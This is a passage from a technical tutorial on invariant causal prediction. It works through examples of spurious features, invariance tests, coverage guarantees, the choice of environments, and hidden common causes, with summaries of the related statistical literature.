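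Ali and colleagues match the two methods by setting t = 1/λ. They prove that, averaged over the noise, the squared distance from the true weights is at most 1.69 times as large for early stopping as for ridge. In the example, it is 0.068 for early stopping and 0.126 for ridge. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, find that over a broad class of linear problems, gradient descent's prediction error is also never worse than ridge's by more than a constant factor, and is sometimes much better. They compare the methods on new data from the training distribution, so we can infer little from their result about what happens when someone sets x3.

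Longer training removes the weight on x3 only if the data determine the weights. When there are more features than cases, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and gradient descent from zero ends at the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the only case has x2 = x3 = 1 and y = 1, training gives each feature a weight of 0.5, however long it runs. A second case in which x2 and x3 differ would correct this.

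### Which weights more data removes

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divides the features outside the causal set into two groups. A feature is endogenously spurious if its covariance with the noise in Y, averaged over the environments, is non-zero, and exogenously spurious if that average is zero. In the running example, Z is endogenously spurious, with a covariance of 0.25, and N is exogenously spurious.

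For example, in a program that tells cows from camels in photographs, body shape is the causal feature. Background colour is endogenously spurious, because cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. The temperature at the time of the photograph is exogenously spurious. Including the temperature increases the estimation error by an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the number of photographs, whereas including the background creates a bias that remains however large n is.

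The table gives the weights from the examples above at different sample sizes. For N, it gives the weight's typical magnitude, since the weight averages zero.

| Feature and method | 1,000 cases | 100,000 cases | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, pooled least squares | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| N, least squares beside X1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0 |
| x3, ridge with λ = 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
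| x3, ridge with λ = 100/n | 0.225 | 0.005 | 0 |
| x3, early stopping at t = 10 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.184 |

The two ridge rows differ only in how the penalty scales. A fixed penalty added to the average squared error has the same influence as the data grow. If the penalty is added to the total squared error instead, λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the weight on x3 disappears. So x3 can keep a lasting weight even though it is exogenously spurious, because the bias comes from the method rather than the data. Reducing the penalty or training for longer fixes this bias, but neither removes the weight on Z.

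Some cases also fit the classification awkwardly. The suppressor D is exogenously spurious because it is independent of e, but it keeps a weight of −0.67 as long as Z is in the regression. Fan and colleagues allow for this, noting that features correlated with an endogenous feature can also help predict the noise. If g were −1 in Environment 2, Z would count as exogenously spurious, although its relation to Y would still reverse between environments.

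Penalties that set small weights to exactly zero, such as the lasso, can remove features like N, but they are unreliable against features like Z. Fan and Liao prove that, under general conditions, penalized least squares cannot both estimate the causal weights correctly and reliably exclude everything else if even one feature is correlated with the noise. They also ran a simulation with 200 cases, five causes and 45 other features that partly depended on the noise in Y. With a weak penalty, the regression kept all five causes and about 38 of the 45 others. With the strongest penalty they tried, it kept on average only 3.6 of the causes and still kept 2.6 of the others. Their own method, which requires the residuals to be uncorrelated with both the selected features and transformations of them, such as their squares, kept all five causes and almost none of the others.

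Janzing (2019) argues in *Causal Regularization* that sampling noise and hidden common causes distort the weights through the same term in the least-squares formula, so a penalty that reduces one distortion can also reduce the other, even with unlimited data. His argument assumes that many independent hidden sources influence the features and the target through randomly drawn coefficients, and he asks readers not to repeat the conclusion without mentioning how strong the assumptions are. The running example does not meet these assumptions, and a ridge penalty of 0.1 lowers its pooled weight on Z only from 0.099 to 0.088. The weight on Z happens to reach zero at a penalty of 2.5, but by then the weight on X1 has fallen to 0.5, and setting X1 by hand causes an unbounded error instead.

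More data from a single environment would not show that Z is non-causal either. Fan and colleagues prove that for any weights that include a non-causal feature, there is a distribution consistent with the true causal weights under which those wrong weights are the best possible predictor. Environment 1 is an example if its variables are jointly normal. Its data look exactly as they would if X1 and Z both caused Y with weights of 0.5 and the remaining noise had variance 0.5. Only the data from Environment 2, where the weight on Z is −0.4, rule out that explanation.

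## Running invariant causal prediction step by step

In the running example, the least-squares weights on X1 and Z differ between the two environments, so the two features are not an invariant set. ICP makes the same comparison for every subset of the features.

### The algorithm

The null hypothesis for a set S is that S is invariant. For linear models, Peters and colleagues take this to mean that their invariance assumption holds with weights γ that are zero for every feature outside S and noise that is independent of the features in S.

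The analyst can test the hypothesis without searching for γ, by regressing Y on S with least squares in each environment and checking whether the weights and residuals match across environments. If the hypothesis is true, the weights equal γ in every environment, because the noise is independent of the features in S.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose a significance level α, such as 5%, and test the null hypothesis at that level for every set of features, including the empty set.
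2. Select the features that belong to every accepted set, meaning every set that the test did not reject.
3. For each accepted set, fit one regression to the pooled data and calculate a confidence interval for each weight, using exactly zero for features outside the set. The final confidence set for a feature's weight is the union of its intervals from all the accepted sets.

Three features have 8 subsets, and ten have 1,024. The empty set is invariant if Y has the same distribution in every environment. If the test accepts the empty set, ICP selects nothing, because no feature can belong to every accepted set. Peters and colleagues also select nothing if the test rejects every set. The analyst chooses the level α, which is 1% by default in Peters and colleagues' R package, according to R Documentation's *Invariant Causal Prediction*.

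Pooling the data in step 3 is safe if the set is invariant, even though pooling gave Z its misleading weight earlier, because Y then has the same relation to the set's features in every environment, even if the features themselves have different distributions. If the test accepted a set by mistake, that set's intervals may be wrong, but including them can only make the union larger.

### Two tests for invariance

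Comparing whole distributions of residuals is difficult, so both tests that Peters and colleagues propose check only whether the weights and the residual variance are the same in every environment. Every invariant set meets this weaker condition, so using it does not raise the risk of rejecting an invariant set. But some sets that are not invariant also meet it. Suppose Y = X1 + e, and an intervention changes the shape of X1's distribution but not its mean or variance. Y's mean and variance also stay the same, so the empty set meets the weaker condition even though the distribution of Y has changed.

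Method I uses a test that Chow published in 1960. It leaves out one environment at a time. The analyst fits least squares to all the other environments, uses the fitted weights to predict Y in the environment left out, and puts the prediction errors in a vector D. Even for an invariant set, these errors vary because of the noise in Y and because the weights are only estimates. If the noise has variance σ², the covariance matrix of the errors is σ² times

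Σ = I + Xe(X₋eᵀX₋e)⁻¹Xeᵀ,

where Xe holds the features in S for the environment left out, X₋e holds them for the other environments, and both include a column of ones for the intercept. The test statistic is

DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (σ̂²ne),

where ne is the number of cases left out and σ̂² is the residual variance estimated from the other environments.

In large samples, the test statistic is roughly the mean squared prediction error in the environment left out, divided by the residual variance elsewhere. For an invariant set, it should be close to 1, and if the noise is normal, it has an F distribution with ne and n₋e − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where n₋e is the number of cases in the other environments and |S| is the number of features in the set. The test rejects S if the p-value for any environment is below α divided by the number of environments (a Bonferroni correction). With ten environments and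 α = 5%, each comparison has at most a 0.5% chance of rejecting an invariant set, so the chance that any of them does is at most 5%.

Method I assumes normal noise. It also inverts a matrix with one row for each case left out, which is slow for large samples, so Peters and colleagues suggest using a random subsample of a few hundred cases.

Method II is faster because it fits only one regression, to the pooled data, and then compares the residuals. For each environment, a t-test compares the mean residual there with the mean in the other environments, and an F-test does the same for the variances. The method multiplies the smallest p-value from each type of test by the number of environments, then doubles the smaller result to get the p-value for the set. With two environments, rejecting the set requires at least one of the original p-values to be below α/4, or 1.25% when α is 5%. This is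 stricter than necessary, since with only two environments, both comparisons are the same.

Method II is approximate because it ignores the estimation error in the pooled weights. But unlike Method I, it extends easily to logistic regression and nonlinear models.

A more serious weakness of Method II is that it never compares the weights directly. Suppose g were −1 in Environment 2 of the running example. The weights on X1 and Z would be 0.5 and 0.5 in Environment 1, and 0.5 and −0.5 in Environment 2. But the pooled fit would give X1 a weight of 1 and Z a weight of zero, so the residual would be e in both environments. Its mean and variance would match exactly across environments, and Method II would have no power to reject {X1, Z}, however much data there was. Method I would reject it easily, because the weights from Environment 1 would give a mean squared error in Environment 2 of 13 times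 the residual variance. causalicp, a Python implementation of ICP, offers only Method II, so its users face this problem.

### The eight subsets of the running example

With g back at −0.5 in Environment 2 and unlimited data, the regressions give the following results. The weights are listed in the same order as the features in the set.

| Set | Weights, Environment 1 | Weights, Environment 2 | Residual variances | Invariant? |
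|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | none | none | 2 and 5 | No |
| {X1} | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| {Z} | 0.67 | −1.11 | 0.67 and 2.22 | No |
| {N} | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 | No |
| {X1, Z} | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, −0.4 | 0.5 and 0.8 | No |
| {X1, N} | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| {Z, N} | 0.67, 0 | −1.11, 0 | 0.67 and 2.22 | No |
| {X1, Z, N} | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.8, −0.4, 0 | 0.5 and 0.8 | No |

Only {X1} and {X1, N} pass, and their intersection is {X1}. Rejecting {N} requires comparing the residual variances as well as the weights. N's weight is zero in both environments, but the residual contains all of Y, which varies more in Environment 2.

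ICP removes Z and N for different reasons. Every set that contains Z fails the invariance test, but {X1, N} passes. Once X1 is known, N has no relation to Y in either environment, so adding N changes neither the weight on X1 nor the residuals. No test of invariance can rule N out, even with unlimited data. ICP drops N only because {X1} also passes without it. An analyst who fitted a regression to the invariant set {X1, N} would still give N a small weight by chance.

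With limited data, the result also depends on which test the analyst uses. The next table gives the large-sample value of the Method I statistic and the residual variances that Method II compares. Adding N to a set changes none of these numbers.

| Set | Method I, Environment 1 left out | Method I, Environment 2 left out | Method II, residual variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2 and 5 |
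| {X1} | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| {Z} | 4.6 | 14 | 2.41 and 4.54 |
| {X1, Z} | 3.1 | 8.1 | 0.84 and 1.11 |

For {X1, Z}, Method I has to detect a ratio of 8.1, but Method II a ratio of only about 1.3, because the pooled weights are a compromise that fits both environments fairly well. With 100 cases from each environment, normal variables and an α of 5%, Method I rejects all six non-invariant sets in almost every sample. By an approximate calculation, Method II rejects the empty set in about 98% of samples, {Z} in about 80% and {X1, Z} in only about 10%.

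Accepting {X1, Z} by mistake does not harm the selection, because the test will usually accept {X1} as well, and the intersection is still {X1}. Accepting {Z} by mistake is much worse, because {X1} and {Z} share no features, so ICP selects nothing. For ICP to find a cause, the test has to reject every set that lacks it, but it does not have to reject every set that contains an unstable feature.

The confidence interval for each weight is the union of its intervals from the same accepted sets. Suppose there are 500 cases from each environment, the test accepts only {X1} and {X1, N}, and the estimated weights equal the true ones. The interval for the weight on X1 is 1 ± 0.039 from the first set and 1 ± 0.045 from the second, which is wider because it allows for two weights. Their union runs from 0.955 to 1.045. The union for N runs from −0.045 to 0.045, and the union for Z contains only zero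 because no accepted set contains Z. If the test had also accepted the two sets that contain both X1 and Z, the confidence set for Z would include zero and the values from about 0.05 to 0.15.

### The coverage guarantee

Let S* be the set of direct causes, and suppose the invariance assumption holds for it. The proof of the coverage guarantee is then very short:

P(ICP selects only members of S*) ≥ P(the test accepts S*) ≥ 1 − α.

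If the test accepts S*, then S* is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*. Since S* is invariant, a valid test at level α rejects it with probability at most α.

ICP can run 1,024 tests at the 5% level without correcting for their number because its guarantee depends only on the test of S*. If that test accepts S*, errors in the other tests cannot add a non-cause to the selection, although they can remove a cause from it.

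Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, show this in another way by giving each feature its own p-value. The p-value for a feature is the largest p-value among all the sets that do not contain it, and ICP selects the feature if this is at most α. In the running example, the p-value for X1 is the largest of those for the empty set, {Z}, {N} and {Z, N}. For any feature that is not a cause, S* is among the sets without it, so the feature's p-value is at least as large as the p-value for S*. ICP can therefore select a non-cause only if the p-value for S* is at most α, and this is the same event whichever non-cause it is. (If the test rejects every set, Li and Goeman's version selects every feature instead of none. The guarantee holds under both conventions, because this can happen only when the test rejects S*.)

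The confidence sets contain the true weights with probability at least 1 − 2α, which is 90% when α is 5%. They can fail only if the test rejects S* or the intervals calculated from S* don't contain the true weights, and each of these has a probability of at most α.

Peters and colleagues checked the selection guarantee on simulated data. They chose 100 settings for random linear models with normal noise, generated 1,000 data sets in each setting, and gave ICP only two environments, one observational and one with interventions. ICP selected a non-cause in at most about 5% of data sets, and often in fewer. Each of the six alternatives, which included pooled regression and several methods that estimate a whole causal graph, had error rates of 40% or more in some settings. ICP was less successful at recovering the exact set of causes. It did best in 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for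 LiNGAM, a method that infers the direction of causation from non-normal noise.

The guarantee limits how often ICP includes a non-cause across samples, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular selection is right. Suppose ICP selects nothing in 90% of samples and includes a non-cause in 5%. This satisfies the guarantee, but half of the non-empty selections include a non-cause.

### Causes that ICP misses

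ICP can satisfy the guarantee without finding every cause, or even any, because a procedure that always selected nothing would satisfy it too.

ICP can miss causes even with unlimited data. For example, suppose features A and B both influence C, C is the only direct cause of Y, and the environments differ only because of interventions on A and B. Then {C} is invariant, but so is {A, B}, because everything that differs between the environments reaches Y through A and B. The two sets share no features, so ICP selects nothing. If A also influences Y directly, every invariant set contains A, and ICP selects A but still misses C.

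*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives graphs like these and works out which causes ICP selects when its tests make no mistakes. The result assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no dependence disappears through exact cancellation. ICP then selects a direct cause of Y exactly when the environments act on it directly, or when it is a direct cause of another variable that the environments act on directly and that influences Y. In the example, C meets neither condition. The next section covers what this implies for choosing environments.

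With limited data, ICP often misses many more causes. Li and Goeman simulated ten features, eight of them direct causes, with 50 cases from each of 11 environments. One environment was observational, and each of the others shifted the mean of a single feature by 1. At α = 5%, ICP found an average of 1.37 of the eight causes.

The same tests give more information than the intersection alone. For any group of features, we can count how many are in each accepted set. Li and Goeman prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the smallest of these counts is a lower limit on the number of direct causes in the group, for all groups at once. The proof again depends only on the test accepting S*. If it does, the number of direct causes in the group is one of the counts, so it cannot be below the smallest.

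For all ten features together, the lower limit on the number of causes is the size of the smallest accepted set, which averaged 3.24 in the simulation. So the data typically showed that there were at least three causes, even though ICP could identify only one or two. In one simulated data set with α = 20%, ICP selected only feature 4, but the lower limit for features 1, 4, 6 and 9 was three, which was the true number of causes among them.

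### Which sets are invariant

In the running example, the invariant sets are exactly the ones that contain X1 and do not contain Z. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that this pattern holds in general under three conditions:

- No environment changes the equation for Y or the distribution of its noise.
- For every set that contains a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given the set differs between at least two environments.
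- The same is true of every set that lacks a direct cause of Y.

By the theorem, a set is then invariant if and only if it contains every direct cause of Y and no descendant of Y. Patel compares whole distributions, so the result does not require linear equations.

One half of the proof uses only the first condition. In a structural equation model with independent noise terms, Y is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. Conditioning on non-descendants as well as the direct causes therefore leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, and since that distribution is the same in every environment, the larger set is invariant too. The other half follows from the second and third conditions, which simply assume that all the other sets are not invariant, so the theorem is less powerful than it might seem. Patel acknowledges that the conditions are not derived from weaker assumptions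 about the causal graph, and says they are stated separately to identify which one is responsible when the result fails.

The theorem implies that if k of the features are neither direct causes nor descendants of Y, there are 2^k invariant sets. In the running example, N is the only such feature, so there are two invariant sets. With 20 such features, there would be more than a million. The smallest invariant set consists of the direct causes, and all the others contain it, so their intersection is exactly the direct causes. Under Patel's conditions, ICP therefore finds every direct cause if its tests make no mistakes.

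The example with A, B and C does not meet the third condition, because {A, B} is invariant even though it lacks the direct cause C. Neither {C} nor {A, B} contains a smaller invariant set, so there is no unique smallest one. Philip Dawid described a similar case in the discussion published with Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, the journal version of the original paper. He pointed out that the data give no reason to prefer one such set to another, or to expect either to remain invariant in a new environment. For instance, {A, B} would no longer be invariant if someone later set C from outside. ICP avoids choosing between the two sets by selecting no variables.

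### Patel's eight-variable simulation

Patel tested the theorem's predictions on eight randomly generated models, each with eight features, three direct causes and five environments. The equations were nonlinear, and Patel designed the interventions to meet the three conditions. The test used a flexible regression and compared the residuals across environments among cases with similar features. The table gives the average rates over the eight models.

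| Result | 500 cases | 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of direct causes accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sets with only some of the causes rejected | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Direct causes plus one non-descendant accepted | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Single descendants rejected | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Direct causes accepted and every smaller set rejected | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The third row is the most important for the theorem. The test accepted between 92% and 100% of these larger sets. Those rates are much too high for the direct causes to be the only invariant set, because a good test would then reject nearly all of them. The difference between 92% and 100% means little with only eight models, and a test at the 5% level should reject about one invariant set in 20 anyway.

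The simulation provides weaker evidence about descendants, because Patel tested them only on their own. Sets that combine the direct causes with a descendant are harder to reject, as {X1, Z} was for Method II in the running example. In a separate experiment with ten features and 2,000 cases, the same test rejected these sets only 28% of the time. ICP can tolerate this mistake as long as the test also accepts the direct causes alone.

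The last row shows a more serious problem. With three direct causes, the test has to reject all 37 sets of fewer than three features, including the empty set. Each of these sets lacks at least one cause, and accepting a set removes the causes it lacks from the intersection. Although the test was usually right about each set, it rejected all 37 in only three of the eight models with 500 cases, and in seven with 2,000. With 500 cases, ICP would therefore have missed at least one cause in the other five models.

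## Choosing environments and diagnosing empty or failed results

ICP finds causes only through differences between environments. If the environments don't differ in the right ways, it selects nothing. Some ways of defining the environments can also make it select an effect of the target.

### What can serve as an environment

An environment can be an experiment, a place or a period, even if the analyst doesn't know exactly what changed. Peters and colleagues require the equation for Y and its noise to stay the same across environments.

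An analyst with a single data set can create environments by splitting it on a variable U, for example into cases with high and low values. This is valid if Y does not influence U, even indirectly, and no hidden variable influences both. Then U carries no further information about Y once Y's direct causes are known, so the distribution of Y given those causes is the same in both parts. A variable measured before Y is often a good choice because Y cannot influence it.

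Peters and colleagues expect the method to work better if U is not one of the features. If U is a feature and the data are jointly normal, for example, every set that contains U passes the test, because knowing which part a case came from adds nothing once U is included. One of these sets is {U}, so ICP can select at most U.

Splitting on an effect of the target is much worse. Suppose an analyst splits Environment 1 of the running example, with normal variables, into cases with Z above zero and cases with Z below zero. Cases with a high value of e, the noise in Y, tend to have a high Z. The regression of Y on X1 therefore has an intercept of 0.58 in the upper half and −0.58 in the lower half, so {X1} fails. But {Z} passes, with a weight of 2/3 in both halves, and so does every other set that contains Z. All the sets without Z fail, so with enough data ICP selects only Z.

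The same thing could happen if someone predicting the severity of patients' illness grouped the patients by length of stay, which depends on severity. Splitting the data on Y itself makes every set of features fail, because no features can account for one group having only high values of Y and the other only low ones.

### What pooling gains and loses

An analyst with many small environments can combine some of them without losing the guarantee, because if Y has the same distribution given its causes in two environments, it also has that distribution in a mixture of them. Combining environments gives each comparison more data and reduces the number of comparisons the test has to correct for.

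Pooling environments can hide the differences that ICP uses. Suppose X1 has variances of 1, 4 and 2.5 in three environments of equal size. Y then has variances of 2, 5 and 3.5, so ICP rejects the empty set. Pooling the first two leaves two environments, and Y has a variance of 3.5 in both. The empty set then passes any test that compares only means and variances, and ICP selects nothing. Adding environments can only reduce the number of invariant sets, so with perfect tests it can only add to the causes ICP finds. Peters and colleagues suggest keeping environments separate when each has plenty of data. An analyst can also try several ways of pooling and combine the results, but this requires a stricter significance level.

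Sometimes there is little choice of environments. Peters and colleagues analysed yeast data in which each of 1,479 deletion strains lacked a different gene and supplied a single measurement. They used 160 unmodified strains as one environment and pooled about two-thirds of the deletion strains at a time into another. They left out any strain that lacked the target gene, because deleting that gene is an intervention on Y.

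### Conditions for finding every cause

Theorem 2 of Peters and colleagues gives three situations in which ICP finds all the direct causes if its tests make no mistakes. It assumes linear equations, normal noise in the observational data and no hidden variables. Any one of the following is enough:

- For every feature, some environment sets that feature alone to a value other than its usual mean.
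- For every feature, some environment changes the noise of that feature alone, by rescaling it so that its variance changes or by adding a shift.
- There are just two environments, and in the second, the noise of every feature changes at once by independent random amounts.

The third situation is the most realistic when an experiment has side effects that nobody can track.

Peters and colleagues give an example in which ICP fails because the interventions set variables to their usual mean. Let Y = X2 + X3 + noise and X3 = −X2 + ε, where X2 and ε have the same distribution with mean zero. The two effects of X2 on Y cancel, so Y is just ε plus noise. Setting X2 to 0 leaves this unchanged. Setting X3 to 0 makes Y equal to X2 plus noise, which has the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP identifies neither cause, although the experiments intervened on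 both.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and sometimes one intervention is enough. Suppose A influences B, both influence Y, and

B = A + k, Y = A + B + e,

where A, k and e have variance 1. A second environment raises the variance of k to 4 and changes nothing else. The set {B} fails because its weight falls from 1.5 to 1.2, {A} fails because its residual variance rises from 2 to 5, and the empty set fails because the variance of Y rises from 6 to 9. Only {A, B} passes, so ICP finds both causes even though nothing disturbed A. Theorem 3 of Peters and colleagues generalizes this. If one direct cause is influenced directly by all the others, an intervention on it alone reveals them all, except for special values of the weights.

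The conditions in Patel's theorem from the previous section translate into separate practical checks for effects and causes. For each descendant of Y, it is enough that some environment changes an equation on a path from Y to that descendant. For each direct cause, some environment should shift its distribution given the other causes, and that shift must affect Y. It can fail to do so if a large shift in another cause has already pushed Y onto the flat part of its curve.

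If g were 1 in both environments of the running example, both {X1} and {X1, Z} would pass, and ICP would still select only X1. Undisturbed effects therefore don't harm ICP's selection here, but they can harm a predictor built from an arbitrary accepted set.

Leaving causes undisturbed harms the selection. Patel simulated 1,000 features, four of them direct causes, and scored each selection by its Jaccard similarity to the set of causes (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either). The average score was 0.41 when every environment disturbed every cause, 0.15 when each cause was disturbed in only one environment, and 0.03 when no cause was disturbed. As the score fell, the selections became nearly empty, but they still contained few non-causes, at most 0.12 each on average.

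### When the empty set passes

The table shows what happens in the running example when different parts of the model change between the environments. The variance of N also changes in every row, but this makes no difference.

| What changes | Sets that pass | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| X1 and g | {X1}, {X1, N} | X1 |
| X1 only | {X1}, {X1, N}, {X1, Z}, {X1, Z, N} | X1 |
| g only | Empty set, {X1}, {N}, {X1, N} | Nothing |
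| X1, g and the noise in Y | None | Depends on the convention |

In the third row, X1 has a variance of 1 in both environments, so Y has a variance of 2 in both. The empty set therefore passes, and ICP selects nothing however much data there is. The relation between Z and Y still reverses, which is enough to reject every set that contains Z but not to identify what causes Y.

When invariant causal prediction selects no variables, the analyst should first compare the distribution of Y across environments. Gamella and Heinze-Deml prove in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* that, barring exact cancellations, the empty set is invariant (Y has the same distribution in every environment) if and only if no environment intervenes on a variable upstream of Y. If Y's distribution looks the same everywhere, more data from the same environments probably won't help, and the analyst needs an environment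 that intervenes on a different variable.

The exception is a change too small for the test to detect. If the variance of X1 rose only from 1 to 1.5, the variance of Y would rise from 2 to 2.5. By an approximate calculation, Method II at α = 5% would then reject the empty set in about 8% of samples with 100 cases per environment, but in about 85% with 1,000.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml also show how to use the accepted sets to choose the next experiment. With perfect tests, a direct cause appears in at least half of the accepted sets, so they skip features that appear in fewer than half. They also skip features that get zero weight in a regression on all the features. In the third row of the table, X1 and N each appear in two of the four accepted sets and Z appears in none, which rules out Z. In Environment 1, the regression gives weight to X1 and Z but not to N, which rules out N. Only X1 is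 left, and intervening on X1 would make every set without X1 fail.

Their procedure then repeats ICP with the new data, testing only the sets that passed before, because adding environments cannot make a non-invariant set invariant. To keep the overall guarantee, the procedure divides α by the planned number of rounds. With ten rounds and α = 5%, each round uses 0.5%, which makes each test less likely to reject non-invariant sets. Across a wide range of simulated settings, their strategies did better than choosing experiments at random.

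ICP can also select nothing when the empty set fails, if the accepted sets have no feature in common. In the example from the previous section, where A and B influence C and only C influences Y directly, both {C} and {A, B} pass. Every accepted set contains A or C, so Li and Goeman's lower limit for that pair is one, meaning that at least one of the two must be a cause. The same is true of B and C. Li and Goeman call the smallest groups of this kind defining sets. If the empty set passes, there are no defining sets, because the lower limit for every group is zero.

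### When every set fails

In the last row of the table, the variance of the noise in Y rises from 1 to 2 in Environment 2. X1 still has a weight of 1 in both environments, but the residual variance doubles, so {X1} fails along with every other set.

If the assumptions hold, the chance that every set fails is at most α, because the set of direct causes would have to fail too. If every set fails at α = 5%, the analyst has reason to doubt the assumptions. Something may have changed the equation for Y, a hidden variable may be involved, or the test may be unsuitable.

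When ICP accepts no sets, Peters and colleagues select no features, while Li and Goeman select all of them. Both conventions keep the guarantee if the assumptions hold. Li and Goeman reason that ICP excludes a feature only when some accepted set lacks it, so with no accepted sets, it can't exclude any. Their convention also matches the usual mathematical definition of an intersection over no sets and simplifies the link with their p-values for single features. But if ICP rejects every set because the assumptions are wrong, selecting every feature would put Z in the predictor, so selecting none is safer for keeping unstable features out.

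A very low significance level can hide a poor fit. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues divided a level of 1% by 1,479, so a set of predictors could pass with a p-value of only 0.00001. They therefore made no prediction for a gene unless its best-fitting set had a p-value above 0.1.

Comparing only the weights and intercepts, without the residual variance, works only if the environments also change the mean of X1. In the last row, this comparison would accept {X1}, but it would also accept the empty set because the mean of Y is zero in both environments, so ICP would still select nothing.

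Peters and colleagues suggest another remedy for cases where an intervention may have affected Y in a few unknown environments. If there are ten environments and at most one is affected, the analyst accepts a set if it passes in at least one group of nine. The direct causes then still pass with the required probability, but more of the other sets pass too. With only two environments, the analyst would test each one alone and have nothing to compare it with.

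### What Li and Goeman's error control adds

ICP's guarantee limits the probability of selecting even one non-cause. Li and Goeman also offer a looser guarantee that limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of non-causes among the selected features.

ICP already compares each feature's p-value with α without correcting for the number of features, so relaxing the guarantee in the usual way does not help. Li and Goeman instead test whether each group of features contains any causes. The p-value for a group is the largest p-value among the sets that contain none of its features. They convert this p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the group contains no causes.

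A selection is then acceptable if, for every group,

share of the selection that belongs to the group ≤ α × the group's e-value.

The false discovery proportion is the share of the selection made up of non-causes. For any acceptable selection, it is at most α times an e-value that averages at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most α. The bound holds for all acceptable selections at once, so the analyst can choose among them after seeing the data.

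In one simulated data set with α = 10%, ICP selected three features, and the looser guarantee allowed five, all of them causes. In the data set from the previous section where ICP selected only feature 4, the looser guarantee allowed several sets of seven features, including one with two non-causes. When the interventions were weak and α was small, it often yielded fewer causes than ICP.

Li and Goeman also analysed whether 4,739 American students in two environments earned at least a bachelor's degree, with α = 10%. ICP selected the student's test score and whether the father was a college graduate. The looser guarantee also allowed the selection of an indicator for students who were neither Black nor Hispanic, which Li and Goeman think is more likely a proxy for other social and economic factors than a cause. Their lower limits showed that at least five of a group of eight features were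 causes, although ICP identified only two.

They recommend always reporting these lower limits instead of ICP's selection, since the limits include everything ICP finds and need no extra assumptions. That seems right, but all these guarantees depend on a valid test and on the direct causes being an invariant set. A hidden common cause can invalidate all of them at once.

### Hidden common causes

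Suppose a hidden variable H influences both X1 and Y:

X1 = H + k, Y = X1 + H + e,

where H and e have variance 1, and the variance of k is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Regressing Y on X1 gives the causal weight of 1 plus a bias of Var(H)/(Var(H) + Var(k)). The total is 1.5 in the first environment and 1.2 in the second, so {X1} fails. The empty set also fails, because the variance of Y rises from 6 to 9. If X1 is the only feature, the result looks just like an intervention on Y.

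A hidden common cause H can also lead ICP to select an indirect cause. Let W have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, and let V = W + H and Y = V + H + e. V is the only observed direct cause of Y, but {V} fails because its weight changes from 1.5 to 1.2. {W} passes with a weight of 1, and {W, V} passes with weights of −1 and 2. ICP therefore selects W, which affects Y only through V. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, even a misspecified model leads ICP to select only direct or indirect causes of Y with probability at least 1 − α.

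Some hidden variables leave invariance intact. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, show that a hidden variable between a feature and the target Y preserves invariance as long as no environment intervenes on it and it introduces no confounding. The feature then counts as a direct cause of Y. A hidden cause of Y that has no link to Y's other causes is also harmless, because it becomes part of the noise.

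When the features and Y may share hidden causes, Peters and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. For some set of weights, Y minus the weighted sum of the features must have the same distribution in every environment, but this remainder may depend on the features. In the example with X1 and H, a weight of 1 leaves H + e, which has a variance of 2 in both environments, and no other weight gives matching variances. The coverage guarantee still holds if the environments do not affect H or the equation for Y. However, least squares no longer gives the right weights, which makes them hard to find. Trying ten values for each of ten weights would mean testing ten billion combinations.

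Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2019), in *Causal Dantzig*, avoid the search by assuming more about the environments. They require all the equations to stay the same, with each environment only adding something to the noise of the features, independently of the original noise. The average product of each feature with Y's noise term is then the same in every environment, even when hidden variables make it non-zero. With one feature and two environments, this gives

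weight = (difference in the average of X1Y) / (difference in the average of X1²).

In the example, the average of X1Y is 3 in one environment and 6 in the other, and the average of X1² is 2 and 5. Both averages rise by 3, so the estimated weight is 3/3 = 1, which is correct. With several features, a matrix of such differences replaces the denominator, and the method solves for all the weights at once without testing subsets. Rothenhäusler and colleagues tried it on a model with a hidden common cause and three features, two of them effects of the target. With 1,000 cases per environment, it estimated weights of −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, where the true weights were 0, 1 and 0.

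The causal Dantzig can determine the weights only if every feature is disturbed in at least one environment. Even when the weights are not determined, any solution has residuals with the same distribution in new environments that disturb only the features already disturbed, however strongly. The method also tolerates measurement error in the features if the error has the same distribution in every environment. It can work with two environments that differ only in their variances, whereas instrumental variables, the standard approach to hidden common causes, need at least as many outside variables as features and a shift in the features' means.

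The causal Dantzig depends on the assumption about additive changes. In the running example, g changes between environments, which changes the equation for Z and violates the assumption. The causal Dantzig then gives 1.4X1 + 0.4Z, with four times as much weight on Z as pooled least squares. Hard interventions also violate the assumption. Setting X1 directly removes its dependence on H, so the average product of X1 with the noise term H + e drops from 1 to 0.

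Borriero and colleagues use instrumental variables to test invariance when there are hidden common causes. They simulated two targets, eight observed features and five hidden variables, with 1,000 cases. They recovered the correct set of causes in 92% of 50 runs, compared with 18% when they did not account for the confounding. The analyst has to know in advance which effects might be confounded and have a valid instrument for each. The procedure also picks one accepted set by how well it fits instead of intersecting all accepted sets, so ICP's coverage proof does not apply.

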